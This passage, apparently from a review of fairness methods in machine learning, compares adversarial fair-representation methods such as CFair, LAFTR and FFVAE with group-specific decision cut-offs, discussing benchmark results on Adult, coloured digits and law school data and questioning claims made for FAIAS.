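The comparison may understate what careful adversarial training can do, because Han and colleagues gave every method the same 150-step schedule and kept the adversary's weight fixed between 0.2 and 4. Zhang and colleagues had to raise that weight steadily over thousands of steps. But a method that works only after this tuning is harder for others to use. The 2025 comparison on Adult in an earlier section found similar instability.

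*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) is an earlier benchmark that tested adversaries on representations. The team trained about 3,000 models, with three random starts for each setting. They dropped Zhang and colleagues' method because it remained very unstable even after an extensive search for good settings, so their results cover only adversarial methods that they managed to train.

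One experiment used the Adult dataset with age as the sensitive feature. In the training data, people under 30 made up 6% of the high earners and 36% of the others. The test set of 908 people had equal numbers from each combination of age group and income. The table includes FFVAE, which uses an adversary to separate the sensitive part of a representation from the rest.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Average gap in true and false positive rates | Age group recovered |
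|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71% | 22 points | 23 points | 65% |
| CFair | 80% | 2 points | 4 points | 54% |
| CFair without equal weighting of outcomes | 75% | 2 points | 3 points | 53% |
| LAFTR, for equalized odds | 65% | 17 points | 18 points | 47% |
| FFVAE | 62% | 19 points | 19 points | 98% |

CFair seems to improve both accuracy and fairness, but half of its test set were high earners, compared with a quarter of its training data. Giving both outcomes equal weight in training prepares a network for that change, and accounts for 5 of CFair's 9 points. Some of the rest may come from network size, since CFair's representation had 60 numbers per person, while the ordinary network's had 16 and LAFTR's had 8. Reddy and colleagues also used the test set to choose the best value in each column separately, so a row may combine results from different trained models. Their tables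 give only averages, but their charts show that nearly every method's results varied noticeably between random starts in some experiments, with LAFTR the most stable.

The clearest gain came from artificial images. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was even. In training, 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd ones had a blue background, but in the test set the colour was unrelated to the answer. An ordinary fully connected network reached 81% accuracy with a gap of 35 points between colours. LAFTR for demographic parity reached 92% with a gap of 15 points. This fits Jones and Glocker's account, because the colour was easy to recognise and its link to the answer disappeared in the test. But a new classifier could recover the colour from LAFTR's representation with 100% accuracy. Reddy and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind give fairer results mainly because their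 losses balance the groups, and only partly because they remove information.

When the link was stronger, with a blue background on 1% of even digits and 99% of odd ones, LAFTR's advantage largely disappeared. Its accuracy fell to 65% and its gap rose to 70 points.

A change of task can also undo the benefit. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained fair representations to predict one outcome and then used them to predict others. All the methods did worse when the new outcome had little connection to the first. On some health-insurance tasks, the fair representations led to larger gaps than untreated data did. These results are less encouraging than LAFTR's earlier ones on insurance records.

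### Changing the cut-offs instead

A simpler alternative gives each group its own cut-off without retraining the model. For demographic parity, the cut-offs must select the same share of every group, and matching the shares exactly sometimes requires choosing at random between two cut-offs. For equalized odds, they must match the error rates instead. This method requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and it openly treats people with the same score differently depending on their group.

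*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, tested Fairlearn's post-processing method on eight evaluations drawn from seven data sources. The sensitive features included race, sex, income band and type of business. Under the demographic parity setting, the gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5. Much of the apparent failure in the large-gap cases came from tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants in the COMPAS test set. When the evaluation ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining case, a random forest, also improved when the software chose the cut-offs on data that the model had not been trained on.

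On law school records, the method cut a gap of about 34 points to between 1 and 1.4 for all three models, but accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point for the random forest, 14.8 for logistic regression and 15.9 for gradient-boosted trees. These figures overstate the accuracy lost to parity, because the new cut-offs were also chosen for the best balanced accuracy, while the original models used the usual cut-off of 0.5. In one lending dataset, the same change in cut-offs made the share of borrowers predicted to default almost equal across income groups, but raised it from under 4% to about 40% in every group, twice the true rate.

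The evaluation included no adversarial methods, so it cannot show whether they work better than changing cut-offs. But changing cut-offs is quick and repeatable, and Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that it is hard to beat when the underlying model is accurate. An adversarial method therefore needs to be compared with the best available model after group-specific cut-offs are applied, as well as with the same model left uncorrected.

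### Does FAIAS avoid the cost?

Wang and Huang reported that FAIAS was the most accurate method on all their datasets, and Jang and colleagues reported that it beat their baseline in both accuracy and fairness on CelebA. Both results are consistent with the theory. These accuracies are well below the limit set by the base-rate bound, and the bound does not apply to the equalized odds measure that Jang and colleagues used.

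The 2019 experiments split each dataset at random, so the training and test data followed the same distribution. Hiding features therefore could not improve the best possible prediction, and any improvement must have come from how the network learned from limited data. The random mask is one possible cause, since randomly dropping inputs during training is a common way to reduce overfitting and is unrelated to fairness.

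Several comparisons, all with the same network and the same amount of tuning, would separate these explanations:

- the network trained on all the features, with one cut-off for everyone and then with group-specific cut-offs;
- the network trained without the sensitive feature;
- the network trained with random masks that hide as many features as the selector does, but without regard to which ones.

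If FAIAS beat all of these over ten or more splits, the claim would have support. Jang and colleagues included only the first of the three comparisons. They used both kinds of cut-off, and their plots favour FAIAS.

Neither Han and colleagues nor Reddy and colleagues tested FAIAS, although the 2019 version was available to both. So far, the claim that it avoids losing accuracy is based on experiments by the researchers who proposed it.
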